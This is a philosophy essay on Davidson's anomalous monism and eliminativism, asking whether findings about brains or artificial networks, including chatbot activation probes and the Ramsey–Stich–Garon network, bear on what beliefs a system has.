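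Supervenience doesn't support the idea that neural findings are irrelevant to belief, since it implies that two drivers with different beliefs must also differ physically. But it leaves open where the difference lies. Fitz and Gumm point out that weak supervenience would be satisfied even if the only physical change accompanying a change of mood were in someone's eyelashes. To find a difference that is useful as evidence, researchers need hedged correlations like the one between the signal and the belief.

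## Whether the argument carries over from brains to artificial networks

The researchers on the river road could see one signal in each driver's brain and almost nothing else. The researcher who studies the chatbot can read every weight and every activation. If the loose connection between brain states and beliefs came from our ignorance of brains, the looseness should disappear in her case. Davidson's *The Material Mind*, delivered in 1971 and published in 1973, describes a case with no such ignorance.

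### An artificial man

Davidson asks us to suppose that scientists can describe everything in the brain in physical terms, and that quantum chance makes no difference to what a person does. They use this knowledge to build a man, Art, from "a few dollars' worth of water and other easily obtainable materials". Art's insides match a human being's in every respect anyone has discovered, and nobody could tell he was artificial by watching him, talking to him or prodding him. When a pin pricks him, he jumps away and makes the sound "Ouch!", and his makers can explain each movement by physics.

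Davidson accepts that each mental event in Art has a physical description. But Art's makers can't work out his psychology from his physics, because they copied a body without using any laws that link bodies with thoughts. They can't tell from their work which state of Art's brain, if any, is the belief that Beethoven died in Vienna. To find out whether he believes it, they have to interpret what he says and does, as they would with anyone else.

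Davidson warns that even if Art's makers used the sort of circuit that engineers put into machines for processing information, they can't conclude that Art is processing information whenever the circuit is active. An engineer uses a computer as an extension of her own faculties, and what is information for her may not be information for Art. The same caution applies to a researcher who finds a unit in a network that responds to reports of closed roads and labels it "closure detector". She can learn from the unit that a text is about a closure, but that doesn't settle whether the network takes anything to be closed.

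Knowing everything that makes Art speak would not settle what he means. If his makers knew exactly which sights and sounds dispose him to say "That's a whale", they would still have to ask what he would say if he learned that the creature was not a mammal. That depends on what he means by "mammal", and so on. Davidson concludes that they would know exactly as much about what Art means as we now know about what human speakers mean.

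Davidson did not doubt that the neurosciences were relevant to psychology "in a broad sense of relevance". He expected knowledge of the brain to make an enormous difference to the study of perception, memory, dreaming and perhaps inference, although for the higher cognitive functions he thought the illumination "must, if I am right, be indirect". In one of his examples, we open Art up, find a radio receiver, and learn that somebody else is sending the signals that move him. We would then no longer be tempted to credit Art with thoughts. Davidson added that any important difference under the skin might make us hesitate.

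Davidson says that Art's being artificial plays no essential part in the argument. He introduced Art only to remove the suspicion that people have mysterious unknown properties. So the argument should not weaken merely because engineers built a system and can read all of it. But Art is a physical copy of a human being, whereas a language model is a program running on ordinary chips. Davidson considered that sort of system in *Representation and Interpretation*, an essay in *Problems of Rationality*, where he imagined a thinking computer whose program we know, along with how the hardware carries it out. A program specifies how to get from some marks to others by their form alone, not what the marks represent. Davidson argued that understanding the program would therefore explain why the computer produces the marks it does, but would not necessarily reveal what it thinks, "or even whether it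 thinks".

### Exact arithmetic on fallible chips

Suppes, replying to *The Material Mind*, called it a classic but thought its physics fanciful, because the physics of the time was not deterministic. Davidson had said that he could do without the assumption of determinism if he made the argument more complicated, and Suppes hoped he would explain how. A network comes much closer to meeting the assumption than a brain does, since engineers design chips so that chance at the smallest scale hardly ever changes a result. The weights and the input text determine, by arithmetic, every activation and the probability of every possible next word. If the program then picks a word at random, it normally uses numbers computed from a starting value, and an engineer who keeps that value can reproduce the picks.

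The sentence "Whenever this network receives this text, it computes these activations" therefore looks like a strict law. If it describes a mathematical function, it has no exceptions, but it is a piece of arithmetic, like 7 × 8 = 56, and does not predict any event. If it describes a machine in a data centre, it is sometimes false, because the power may go off, a chip may overheat, or a stray particle may change a number in memory during the computation.

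Chips that work normally can also give slightly different results, because they round. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with the 1.00, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, adds the other 0.004 and again gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more figures, but a machine that shares a long sum among many processors may add the parts in a different order each time. The activations can then differ in their last digits, and occasionally this changes a word of the output.

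An engineer could add the condition "provided the hardware works properly". If this means that the machine computes what the program specifies, the generalization is empty, because any failure to produce the specified result counts as a hardware fault. If she spells the condition out in terms of voltages, temperatures and stray particles, she is using the vocabulary of physics, not that of weights and activations. By Davidson's standard, a generalization that can be made precise only in another vocabulary is not strict. Generalizations about what a program will do are therefore hedged for the same reason as "someone who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella". Both have exceptions, caused by events such as a power cut or a fainting fit, that their own vocabulary has no terms for.

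The generalization about a well-made computer might fail once in a trillion cases, while the one about umbrellas fails every wet day. Davidson's distinction concerns the vocabulary needed to state the exceptions, so knowing that a generalization is hedged gives us very little idea of how far to trust it.

Even with perfect hardware, the researcher would not have a strict law about belief. The arithmetic lets her calculate activations from text and more text from activations, but she wants to infer a belief from activations. She may know for certain that the chatbot will print "The bridge is closed" and still not know whether this expresses a belief, repeats a notice the user pasted in, or belongs to a story the user asked for. Similarly, Art's makers can predict every movement of his arm but have to judge whether the movement is a greeting.

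### A list for every belief

A network also differs from a person in having a fixed, finite set of possible inputs. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments and can take in 1,000 of them at a time. Each of the 1,000 places can be filled in 50,000 ways, so there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, full-length inputs. Including shorter inputs hardly changes the total. Nobody could write them all down, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

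An interpreter with unlimited time could consider the network's state on every input and decide in each case whether the network believes that the bridge is closed. She could then take the activation patterns from all the cases where she said yes and join them with "or". The result would be a purely numerical description that fitted this network exactly when it had the belief. The same method would work for any other belief, so the mental and the physical seem to match exactly after all.

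Davidson had already granted that such matches exist. In *The Material Mind* he says that if a class of mental events is finite, and each event has a physical description, it follows trivially that some physical description fits the whole class. He thought this was of no scientific interest, because scientists look for connections "supported by instances, whether or not the instances happen to exhaust the cases".

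*Representation and Interpretation* illustrates the point with a man who counts sheep to get to sleep. Occasionally a goat joins the line. The man is too drowsy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat", but he can number the animals and list the sheep as 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12 and the goats as 3, 9, 10 and 11. The list is correct, but he can't use it to predict what the thirteenth animal will be or to form the hypothesis that goats have horns.

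The interpreter's list for the network has the same defect. No entry gives her a reason to expect the next one, and she had to finish interpreting the network before she could write the list. It would not apply to another chatbot, or to a person who believes that the bridge is closed. It might not even apply to the same network after a little more training, which would change the weights and therefore the activations.

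Davidson would object to the list because only the interpreter's judgements bring its entries together, not because the patterns on it vary. Some philosophers had argued that no physical description could fit all greetings, because people greet each other in endless ways, such as bowing, winking and whistling. Davidson called this point fatuous, since things can also acquire a positive electric charge in endless ways, and acquiring a charge is still a physical event.

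Still, the finite number of inputs does weaken Davidson's case. In *The Material Mind* he again compares belief with truth in a formal language, and suggests we know in advance that physics cannot pick out the "open or infinite" classes that mental terms define. But Tarski's theorem applies to languages with infinitely many sentences. For a language with only ten sentences, we could define truth by listing the spellings of the true ones. A single network with a fixed stock of inputs is more like this small language, so the comparison gives no reason to think its beliefs can't be defined in this way.

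The other difficulty concerns Davidson's claim that interpreters never have all the possible evidence. For a network with fixed weights, the possible evidence from its replies is finite, and the imaginary interpreter has all of it. Davidson could answer that the replies are not all the evidence, since he thought beliefs also depend on causal history. He could add that the interpreter used her own standards of reasonableness to weigh the evidence, however complete it was. These are fair answers, but they leave the argument resting on rationality, without the added support of the idea that more evidence can always turn up.

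A short rule would be much more interesting than a list, because only the rule's success with some statements would be a reason to expect success with others. The probe in the bridge case was such a rule. A rule that is right 95 per cent of the time is a hedged generalization of the kind Davidson accepted. Even if a better probe agreed with interpreters in every case that anyone checked, he would still deny that it was a strict law, because interpreters might later have good reason to revise their judgements. Whether he would be right depends on the argument from rationality, which has the same weaknesses for networks as for brains.

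### Copies and reruns

One of the better replies to the objection from supervenience is that the link between the complete physical state of the woman at the notice and her belief is not a law, because a single instance can't confirm it. Nobody can put her back into the exact state she was in at ten past five. But an engineer who has saved a network's weights and the text of a conversation can restore its state at any point, apart from small rounding differences, or start 1,000 copies from there. This reply is harder to make about a network, because its complete state can have as many instances as the engineer likes.

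But if an interpreter decides that the first copy believes that the bridge is closed, she learns nothing more about the belief from the other 999, because they are all in the same state. The generalization would also cover only that state. If the user had typed one word differently, the activations would have been different and the generalization would not apply.

Davidson allowed that a machine offers "one unimportant shortcut", since we could take it apart instead of experimenting on it as we do with people. But he thought that afterwards we could say, in psychological terms, only what the machine would do "under completely specified circumstances". We would not have found any general laws about its behaviour.

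This shortcut is very useful to an interpreter, though it may be unimportant to the search for laws. Davidson held that to understand one sentence we must know what the speaker would say in many situations that never arise. With a person, we see responses in only a few situations, and each question can affect the answer to the next, as seems to have happened in Davidson's experiments with Carlsmith.

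A researcher who has saved a chatbot's state can put each question to a fresh copy. After the chatbot has said that the bridge is closed, she can ask one copy whether to drive or take the ferry, and tell another that the notice dates from last year. She can also change an activation in one copy and compare its answers with those of an unaltered copy. If some copies recommend driving over the bridge, she still has to decide whether the wording of her question was misleading or the chatbot had no settled belief about the bridge. She will have much better evidence than she could get about any human driver, but she will still be judging which interpretation makes sense of the answers as a whole.

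### Neuroscience has no strict laws either

If a physical finding could bear on belief only through a strict law, the same standard would be a problem for neuroscience, because its generalizations have exceptions too. For example, a nerve cell fires when its voltage passes a certain threshold, but not if a toxin has blocked the channels that carry the current or if the cell is too cold. Neuroscientists can add these conditions, but a complete list would have to include conditions from chemistry and physics. Davidson himself thought, in *The Material Mind*, that biology and neurophysiology probably do not reduce to physics.

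Silva (2012) distinguishes three positions that philosophers of science take on hedged laws: that all scientific laws are hedged, that hedged laws are unacceptable, and that basic physics has strict laws while the special sciences, such as biology and psychology, have hedged ones. On the first and third views, the laws of neuroscience are hedged. On the second, its familiar generalizations are not laws unless someone can make them strict.

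Generalizations about network internals have exceptions too. A generalization about what Claude 3 Sonnet does when researchers amplify its Golden Gate Bridge feature would have to allow for unusual prompts, hardware faults, and amplification so strong that the model produced nonsense. It would also apply to only one model.

The lack of a strict law does not make a finding irrelevant. If it did, these sciences would have hardly any relevant findings. A neurologist could not explain a patient's loss of sight by a tumour pressing on the optic nerve, because some people with such tumours still see well. An engineer could not explain garbled output by a faulty memory chip, because such a chip sometimes does no harm. Yet nobody doubts that the tumour and the chip are relevant, and neither example involves belief.

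Defenders of the shield might say that hedged connections are good enough elsewhere but not for belief, where rationality governs one side of the connection. They would then need to explain why rationality makes such connections worthless as evidence. Davidson explains why interpretation can outweigh a neural finding, as it did with the driver who had paid the toll, but not why we should ignore the finding when a driver's words and actions leave it unclear what she believes.

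## Whether the absence of strict laws protects belief from elimination

A scan of the driver who has paid the toll could at most suggest that she holds one belief about one bridge. Eliminativists, by contrast, claim that nobody has ever believed anything. If they are right, the woman at the notice did not come to believe that the bridge was closed, and her friend's explanation of why she took the ferry is false. Readers who hope that Davidson protects belief from neuroscience most want protection from this claim. The eliminativists' argument has two premises.

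1. A neural finding could show that there are no beliefs only if strict laws tied beliefs to neural kinds.
2. There are no such laws.
3. So no neural finding could show that there are no beliefs.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Davidson's case for premise 2 is open to doubt, but we can grant premise 2 here because premise 1 is harder to defend.

Premise 1 has some appeal. Suppose there were a strict law that anyone who believes anything is in neural state N. If neuroscientists searched thousands of brains and never found N, they could deduce that none of those people believed anything, which they could not do without the law. But scientists seldom show by this kind of deduction that something doesn't exist. Chemists had no strict law linking phlogiston with anything. They dropped it because oxygen explained burning better and left phlogiston with nothing to explain. Similarly,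 as Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) point out in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, people stopped believing in witches because they had found better explanations of the calamities they used to blame on witchcraft.

Hedged correlations would not help an eliminativist either. The researchers on the river road could use their signal as evidence only because they had first counted 100 believers by interpretation. If nobody believes anything, that count was wrong, and the signal was never evidence about belief. Such a signal can suggest that one driver lacks one belief, but it can't show that all drivers lack all beliefs. An eliminativist must say what beliefs would have to be like or explain, and then produce evidence that nothing in the brain fits. Davidson accepted a small-scale argument of this kind, without needing a strict law about radios and beliefs, when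 he said that finding a radio receiver inside Art would remove the temptation to credit him with thoughts.

### Folk psychology as a failing theory

Churchland starts from the claim that folk psychology is an empirical theory, with laws of the same form as the laws of physics. Physics has the law that a body with mass m accelerates at f/m when a net force f acts on it, and folk psychology has the law that someone who hopes that p and discovers that p is pleased that p. The letters m and f stand for numbers, while p stands for a proposition. Theories can be false even when everybody takes them for common sense. People once thought it obvious that a moving object soon comes to rest if nothing pushes it.

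An eliminativist can accept Davidson's denial of strict laws and still think that folk psychology is a theory that may turn out to be false. Churchland calls the laws of folk psychology "rough and ready" and writes their exceptions into them. For example, someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, will believe that q, "barring confusion, distraction, etc." This is a hedged law, and Davidson accepted hedged laws.

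Churchland thinks folk psychology is false partly because its categories show no sign of reducing to those of neuroscience. He doesn't rule out a reduction, but he thinks that physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience are growing into a single account of human beings in which beliefs have no place. Davidson can agree that beliefs don't reduce but deny that this counts against them. If his argument is sound, nobody should expect beliefs to match neural kinds. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* defends a similar view with an example from biology. If classical genetics, which deals with patterns of inheritance, fails to reduce to molecular genetics, that is no reason to abandon classical genetics.

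Churchland objects to defending a theory by calling it irreducible. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits, such as mercury, which they thought made metals shine and melt. When atomic chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have replied that "ensouled by mercury" describes only how a substance behaves, that substances with quite different atoms can behave this way, and that alchemy therefore describes a level of organization that chemistry cannot capture. This defence would have saved a bad theory. Churchland's objection is directed at functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, but it also applies to anyone who relies on irreducibility alone. Good and bad theories can both fail to reduce, so irreducibility does not show whether folk psychology is a good theory.

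Davidson explains the irreducibility of his categories better than the alchemist does, since he traces it to the standards of rationality that govern ascriptions of belief. Churchland doubts that these standards make folk psychology special. The law about believing that q relies on logical relations between propositions, but the gas law, by which a gas has the temperature PV/μR, relies on arithmetical relations between numbers, and nobody concludes that gases are subject to norms. Folk psychology seems different, on his view, because we happen to value most of the patterns of thought it describes. This comparison misses part of Davidson's point, because a woman with contradictory beliefs has made a mistake, whereas a gas that departs from the law at high pressure has not. But if there are no beliefs, nobody has made that mistake, so the difference does not refute eliminativism.

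Churchland's other charges do not depend on laws linking mind and brain. He complains that folk psychology explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory or how a fielder runs to catch a ball. He also says it has stagnated, since we are hardly better than Sophocles at explaining people by their beliefs and desires. And it covers less than it once did, since people used to explain winds, rivers and seas by their moods and now explain only human beings and the higher animals that way. These seem to me weak reasons to deny that beliefs exist. A theory of why people take ferries need not explain sleep, and Churchland himself finds folk psychology's everyday success at prediction "remarkable". He concludes only that elimination is a serious possibility. But premise 1 does not help to answer him, because anyone who wants to show that folk psychology is good enough to keep has to defend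 its explanations.

### Sixteen sentences in one set of weights

Ramsey and his co-authors argue from a finding about a network. They think folk psychology implies that beliefs have three features.

- Beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one and keep the rest. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else.
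- They are semantically interpretable. A belief has its typical causes and effects because it is the belief that the train will be late, for example.
- They are causally active, and one belief may be at work while another lies idle.

An example about Inspector Clouseau illustrates causal activity. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. According to folk psychology, there is usually a fact about which of these he did.

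Ramsey and colleagues built a network to show what memory without these features could be like. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 connections. They encoded each sentence as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The training set contained ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". They adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly gave a high value for "Cats have legs" and a low one for "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

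No part of this network stores "Dogs have fur" by itself. Many weights contribute to every answer, and each weight helps to store many sentences. The researchers then trained a second network in the same way with one more true sentence, "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places, and no single difference stored the new sentence. In an older kind of model, with a separate node for each proposition, they could have deleted one node without changing the others.

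They argued that if a model of this sort is the right account of human memory, then there are no beliefs, but they did not claim that human memory works like this. They noted that someone who finds the conclusion absurd could instead use the argument to reject the models.

Part of their case does concern laws, and Davidson has a good reply to it. They could have trained any number of networks on slightly different lists, all of which would store the information that dogs have fur. These networks would form only a "chaotically disjunctive set", with no common feature that the theory of networks could use in a law. Davidson would expect this, and he denied that beliefs need to form a physical kind. *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't* (2021) helps to show why this gives little reason to deny that beliefs exist. It argues that some views that philosophers call eliminativist only dissolve a category.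 When mineralogists found that "jade" covers two different minerals, they did not conclude that jade does not exist.

The argument about discreteness doesn't depend on laws, and Davidson can't easily dismiss it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem he raised in 1963. A man moves his hand while wanting to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and wave to a friend. Any of these desires would make sense of the movement, but he may have acted on only one. Davidson argued that the one he acted on is the one that caused the movement. Folk psychology makes the same assumption about Clouseau. If nothing in a brain could make it true that one reason caused an action and another didn't, Davidson's account of acting for a reason would be in trouble too.

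Davidson might answer that the causes he has in mind are events, such as noticing the fly, and a network also contains events. When the first network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each sentence produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reject the idea that such patterns are beliefs, because a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, while a pattern lasts only as long as the network is processing the sentence. That is a good objection to identifying beliefs with patterns, but it leaves open whether the start of a pattern could be the event of a belief becoming active. Even if it could, every pattern in this network depends on weights that store all the sentences together, so the pattern does not settle which belief Clouseau reasoned from.

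There are better ways to resist the argument of Ramsey and colleagues. They admit that networks might store propositions discretely in some way nobody has noticed, and that discovering this would seriously undermine their case. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew enough about the system could erase that sentence and no other. Researchers can now look for similar hidden order in far larger networks. One could also question whether folk psychology implies anything about how beliefs are stored. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics does not vindicate our everyday belief in tables and chairs, and that this doesn't show there are none. The comparison works only if the everyday idea of belief leaves open how beliefs are stored, which Ramsey and colleagues deny.

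Suppose Ramsey and colleagues are right about that, and brains turn out to resemble their network. We would still have to decide whether there are no beliefs, or whether there are beliefs and people were wrong about what they are like. Copernicus showed that astronomers had been wrong about the planets, but nobody says he showed that there were no planets. The philosopher William Lycan was willing to give up large parts of the everyday theory of belief and still say that people have beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues reply that by such a generous standard phlogiston exists too, since we could say that it was oxygen all along. They offer no rule for telling the cases apart, and call the decision a "judgment call". That decision would depend on how much of the everyday theory survives, not on whether there are strict laws, so premise 1 is false.

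### Starting from mental events

Even if premise 1 were true, Davidson's theory could not prove to an eliminativist that there are beliefs. Davidson begins *Mental Events* by assuming that the causal dependence and the anomalousness of mental events are both "undeniable facts", and tries to explain how both can be true. His principle of causal interaction therefore takes for granted that there are events such as changes of belief, and eliminativists deny that such events exist.

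A farmer who believed in witchcraft could copy Davidson's derivation. He could say that some bewitchings cause cattle to die, that whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers both, and that no strict law mentions bewitching. He could then conclude that every bewitching that kills a cow has some other description, presumably a physical one, and is therefore a physical event. His reasoning would be as good as Davidson's, but it would give no reason to think that a bewitching ever took place.

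An eliminativist can also state her view using Davidson's account of events, on which events are mental only as described. She can agree that something happened in the woman's brain at ten past five but deny that "her coming to believe that the bridge was closed" is a true description of it, or of anything else. Davidson's three principles do not settle whether the description is true.

Davidson's warning that strict psychophysical laws would change the subject does not help here either, because the eliminativist wants people to change it, at least when they explain what somebody did. Davidson also conceded that we cannot draw a clear line between changing the subject and changing what we say about the same subject.

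A popular argument for the existence of beliefs is that eliminativism refutes itself, because a sentence means something only if it expresses a belief, so nobody could meaningfully assert that there are no beliefs. Churchland replies with a comparison that he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, someone might have argued that a man who denies that vital spirit exists must be dead if he is right, so his words are meaningless noise. This assumes the theory of life that the man rejects, just as the popular argument assumes a theory of meaning that eliminativists reject.

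Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, describes a more ambitious argument from Davidson's later work. Davidson held that people need the framework of beliefs and desires to distinguish an objective view of a shared world from a merely subjective one, and so to judge whether any scientific theory is true. If that is right, no science could replace the framework. But the argument does not rely on the absence of strict laws, so if it succeeded, it would protect belief even if there were strict psychophysical laws.

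### The charge that beliefs explain nothing

The absence of strict laws may even help the eliminativist. In his exclusion argument, Jaegwon Kim claimed that if physics can fully explain an event, there is no room for an independent explanation of it.

1. When she turned round, her body moved, and the movement has a sufficient physical explanation. It cites some physical property of the event in her brain that caused it.
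2. A sufficient explanation of an event excludes any other explanation that is independent of it.
3. An explanation that cites the event's being a change of belief is independent, unless that mental property is identical with the physical one or a strict law ties them together.
4. Davidson says that there is no such identity and no such law.
5. So the fact that the event was her coming to believe that the bridge was closed does not help to explain why she turned round.

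Davidson's critics argue that anomalous monism makes mental properties epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effects of their own. Kim's *The myth of non-reductive materialism* (1989) says in its abstract that the theory "makes the mental irrelevant". One premise of the critics' argument is the absence of strict laws, which was supposed to protect belief from elimination.

The argument leads to elimination if we add a principle that Kim calls Alexander's dictum, which *Causal Inheritance* quotes as "To be real is to have causal powers." Yoo, in *New Hope for Non-Reductive Physicalism*, explains that Kim named it after the philosopher Samuel Alexander. If being a belief has no causal powers, then by this principle there is no such property, and no event in the woman's brain was a change of belief. Kim did not want this conclusion. David (1997), in *Kim's Functionalism*, reports that Kim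 thought the only serious options were reductionism, eliminativism and dualism, and that he favoured a reduction that defines mental states by their causal roles. Kim offered his argument as a reason to give up Davidson's position, but a critic who finds reduction and dualism hopeless would be left with elimination.

Davidson first replied that causation holds between events and not in virtue of any of their properties, so physical properties don't cause anything either. Stueber thinks this keeps Davidson's position consistent but gives up too much, because scientists do ask why one event can cause another. For example, they ask which properties of *Helicobacter pylori* let it cause ulcers in an acid stomach. It is likewise reasonable to ask whether the event in the woman's brain made her turn round because it was a change of belief.

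Davidson also pointed to hedged laws, and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin developed this reply in detail. If an explanation needs a law behind it, a hedged one can serve, such as "other things being equal, people who believe that the bridge is closed don't drive towards it". Requiring strict laws would leave only physics with real explanations, since neuroscience probably has no strict laws either. I think this reply shows that having only hedged laws doesn't disqualify beliefs from explaining, although it does not show how two sufficient explanations of one movement can both be needed.

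Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer, and separately Terence Horgan, judged whether a belief made a difference by asking what would have happened without it. If the woman had not believed that the bridge was closed, she would have crossed it, so her belief made a difference. This test can count something as a cause when it is not. If the needle on a car's speedometer had never passed 100, perhaps the tyre would not have burst, but the needle did not burst it. The test can also miss a genuine cause. In a case that Ramsey and colleagues describe, Alice goes to her office because she wants to talk to her research assistant. She also wants to send some email, and might have gone for that reason even if she had not wanted to see him.

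John Campbell has developed a version of this reply based on what happens when somebody intervenes. If a mechanic holds the speedometer needle at 60, the tyre still bursts, so the needle is not the cause. If someone tells the woman that the notice is a year out of date, she will probably walk back to the bridge. People ordinarily test somebody's reasons this way, and the result supports the claim that her belief mattered. But the mechanic can hold the needle still without changing the speed, whereas if supervenience holds, nobody can change the woman's belief without changing something physical. A supporter of the exclusion argument can say that the physical change caused her to walk back.

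Davidson used supervenience to argue that mental properties matter to what an event causes. If two events differ in their mental properties, they must also differ in their physical properties, and everybody agrees that physical properties matter to what an event causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this reverses the order of dependence. Supervenience was supposed to mean that physical differences account for mental ones, so the mental differences do not explain the physical ones.

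The most promising reply is that the two explanations explain different things. Physics explains why the woman's legs moved as they did. Her belief that the bridge was closed and her wish to reach the far bank explain why she set off for the ferry. Similarly, if someone asks a woman why she raised her hand and she answers that brain activity made her muscles contract, he will think she has not answered him, because he wanted to know her reason, perhaps that she was greeting a friend. If movements and actions are different things to explain, a full physical explanation of the movement does not rule out an explanation of the action by reasons.

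This division does not cover every case, because mental states can also explain movements that are not actions. A decision to drink explains why a glass of water moves towards someone's lips. In an example of Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on the other end of his rope, and the thought makes him so nervous that he loses his hold. His desire explains the movement of his hand, but he did not let go intentionally. Physics can also explain these movements, so the conflict returns. According to the encyclopedia, defenders of this reply still have to deal with such cases.

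The reply also assumes that there are actions. Churchland's imagined neuroscience would replace descriptions of actions, such as "she greeted a friend", along with the reasons that explain them. So the reply answers the worry that beliefs exist but do nothing, not the view that there are no actions for beliefs to explain.

Even if beliefs explain nothing, it may not follow that there are no beliefs. An explosion can be the most newsworthy event of the day even though being newsworthy did not cause a bridge to collapse. A defender of Alexander's dictum could answer that this is only a way of describing the explosion and not a real property. Davidson preferred to speak of mental descriptions rather than mental properties, so he could say the same about belief. But a description can be true without naming a causal power, so it could still be true that the woman came to believe the bridge was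 closed. The exclusion argument may therefore show that such descriptions explain nothing, but eliminativists need to show that they are false.

### What the shield still blocks

Failing to find a neural kind that matches each belief would not show that there are no beliefs, although this is a popular argument for elimination. The argument wrongly assumes that if there were beliefs, each would match some neural kind. Suppose researchers scanned 10,000 people who would all say that Paris is the capital of France, and found no pattern that even most of them shared. The researchers could not conclude that nobody believes it, just as an accountant could not conclude that nobody has paid rent because some tenants used cash and others used their phones.

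This protection requires only the distinction between types and tokens, which we can accept without accepting that strict psychophysical laws are impossible. Davidson's argument adds an explanation of why beliefs might never match neural kinds. Even if that explanation fails, the lack of a match would not prove that there are no beliefs.

The scans would be more troubling if the researchers also found that the brain stores everything as Ramsey's network stored its sixteen sentences, with no difference between reasoning from a belief about the hotel and reasoning from a belief about the train. Anyone who thinks that believing requires such a difference would then have evidence that beliefs do not exist, even if they accepted everything Davidson says about strict laws. To answer them, we would have to show that the everyday idea of belief does not require this difference, or find the difference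 somewhere the researchers had not looked.

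## Whether a system has beliefs, and which beliefs it has

A finding about a system's insides can bear on whether the system has beliefs, which beliefs it has, or where those beliefs are located. For each question, the finding may be part of what makes an answer true, evidence for an answer, or a reason to withdraw one. Some people would doubt that a person had any beliefs if the same thing happened in their brain when they reasoned from a belief about the hotel as when they reasoned from a belief about the train. The chatbot researcher's pattern, which goes with the statements the chatbot affirms, seems to bear instead on which beliefs the chatbot has.

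Banknotes are a simpler example of these roles. If the central bank issued a note, that fact makes "This note is genuine" true. The watermark is only evidence, since a forger may copy it. Suppose a cashier accepts a note because of its watermark, then hears that thieves have stolen a roll of the bank's watermarked paper. The news doesn't show that the note is forged, but it takes away her reason for calling it genuine, so she should withdraw that judgment until she has checked further.

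### Davidson's answers

On Davidson's view, findings about a system's insides bear on the three questions as follows.

| | Part of what makes the answer true? | Evidence for an answer? | Reason to withdraw an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: does it have any beliefs? | Only indirectly: something inside must give the system its own dispositions, but many materials would do | Yes, if the system closely resembles known believers | Yes, if the dispositions turn out to belong to someone else |
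| Content: which beliefs does it have? | No: content depends on the pattern of attitudes and on history | Yes, through hedged correlations | Yes, if the finding leads to a better interpretation |
| Location: which physical event is a given change of belief? | Yes: the change of belief is a physical event | Yes, through hedged correlations and timing | Yes, for any particular candidate |

In *Mental Events*, Davidson says that when we find no coherent and plausible pattern in what others think and do, we "simply forego the chance of treating them as persons". So he thinks having beliefs depends on having such a pattern, and hardly at all on what the creature is made of. In *Representation and Interpretation*, he says a creature could think without having been born or being made of flesh, and that learning the philosopher Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips would not change his mind about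 Dennett's mental powers. What happens inside the creature still matters, because Davidson regards beliefs as causal dispositions. For example, a belief that stones can kill, combined with a desire for someone's death, can cause an intention to throw one. If Art, the artificial man, had a radio receiver inside him, that would be a reason to withdraw the claim that he has beliefs, because the dispositions behind his movements would be the sender's.

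Physical facts can also be evidence that something has beliefs. Davidson notes that we can usually tell that a creature thinks by looking at it, or by hearing that it is a man or a woman, without knowing any particular thing it thinks. A surgeon who found an ordinary human brain in a stranger's skull would have similar, fallible evidence. Such facts are evidence because we already know that people think. For an artificial device, Davidson says the only way to tell is to try to interpret its behaviour as we would a person's.

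In the location row, a finding can rule out a candidate for the physical event that was a change of belief without ruling out that the change was some physical event. Suppose a neuroscientist proposes that a certain burst of activity was the woman's coming to believe that the bridge was closed, but the recording shows that the burst began two seconds after she had turned round. If her change of belief caused her to turn, the burst came too late, and the neuroscientist should withdraw the proposal. The recording gives no reason to withdraw the claim that the change of belief was some physical event, because Davidson's argument for that claim does not rely on any particular candidate.

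### Do internals bear only on content?

Some readers might think this table overstates what neuroscience and engineering can show. Researchers calibrate a signal on people whom interpreters have already sorted by what they believe, so they already assume that these people have beliefs. It seems to follow that a signal can help to show which beliefs a believer has, but never whether something has beliefs.

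Researchers have to calibrate a signal on people they already take to have beliefs, but they can then use it as evidence about whether someone else has them. Suppose a man lies motionless after an accident, and his doctors don't know whether he still has beliefs. They have found that in healthy people a certain signal usually follows an obviously false sentence, such as "Ice is hot", and seldom follows a true one. They read him sentences of both kinds, and the signal appears only after the false ones. This is evidence, though not conclusive, that he still has beliefs.

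The objection also separates whether a system has beliefs from which beliefs it has more sharply than Davidson did. In one of his examples, a computer stores the information that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. He denied that the computer knows this, because it has no idea what flights are or where Turin is, and can't tell that "Tuesday" names a day. Someone could add these facts, but each would require others. Davidson concluded that the computer would need a great many beliefs to have even one, and that until then we can say only that the information is represented in the system. If he was right, a finding that supported enough claims about a system's particular beliefs would also support the claim that it had beliefs at all, and a finding that undermined enough of them would count against that claim.

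The objection succeeds against the chatbot researcher's pattern taken by itself. The doctors could rely on their patient's similarity to other people, but the researcher has no population of chatbots that everyone agrees are believers. She also can't look for the doctors' signal in a network that has no biological neurons. Because she calibrated her pattern on what the chatbot affirms, it can't show that affirming something amounts to believing it for the chatbot.

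### The reason the man moved his hand

Another possible objection is that the table makes a system's internals matter too little. The existence row gives them only an indirect part in making the answer true, but Davidson's own account of acting for a reason suggests that they matter more.

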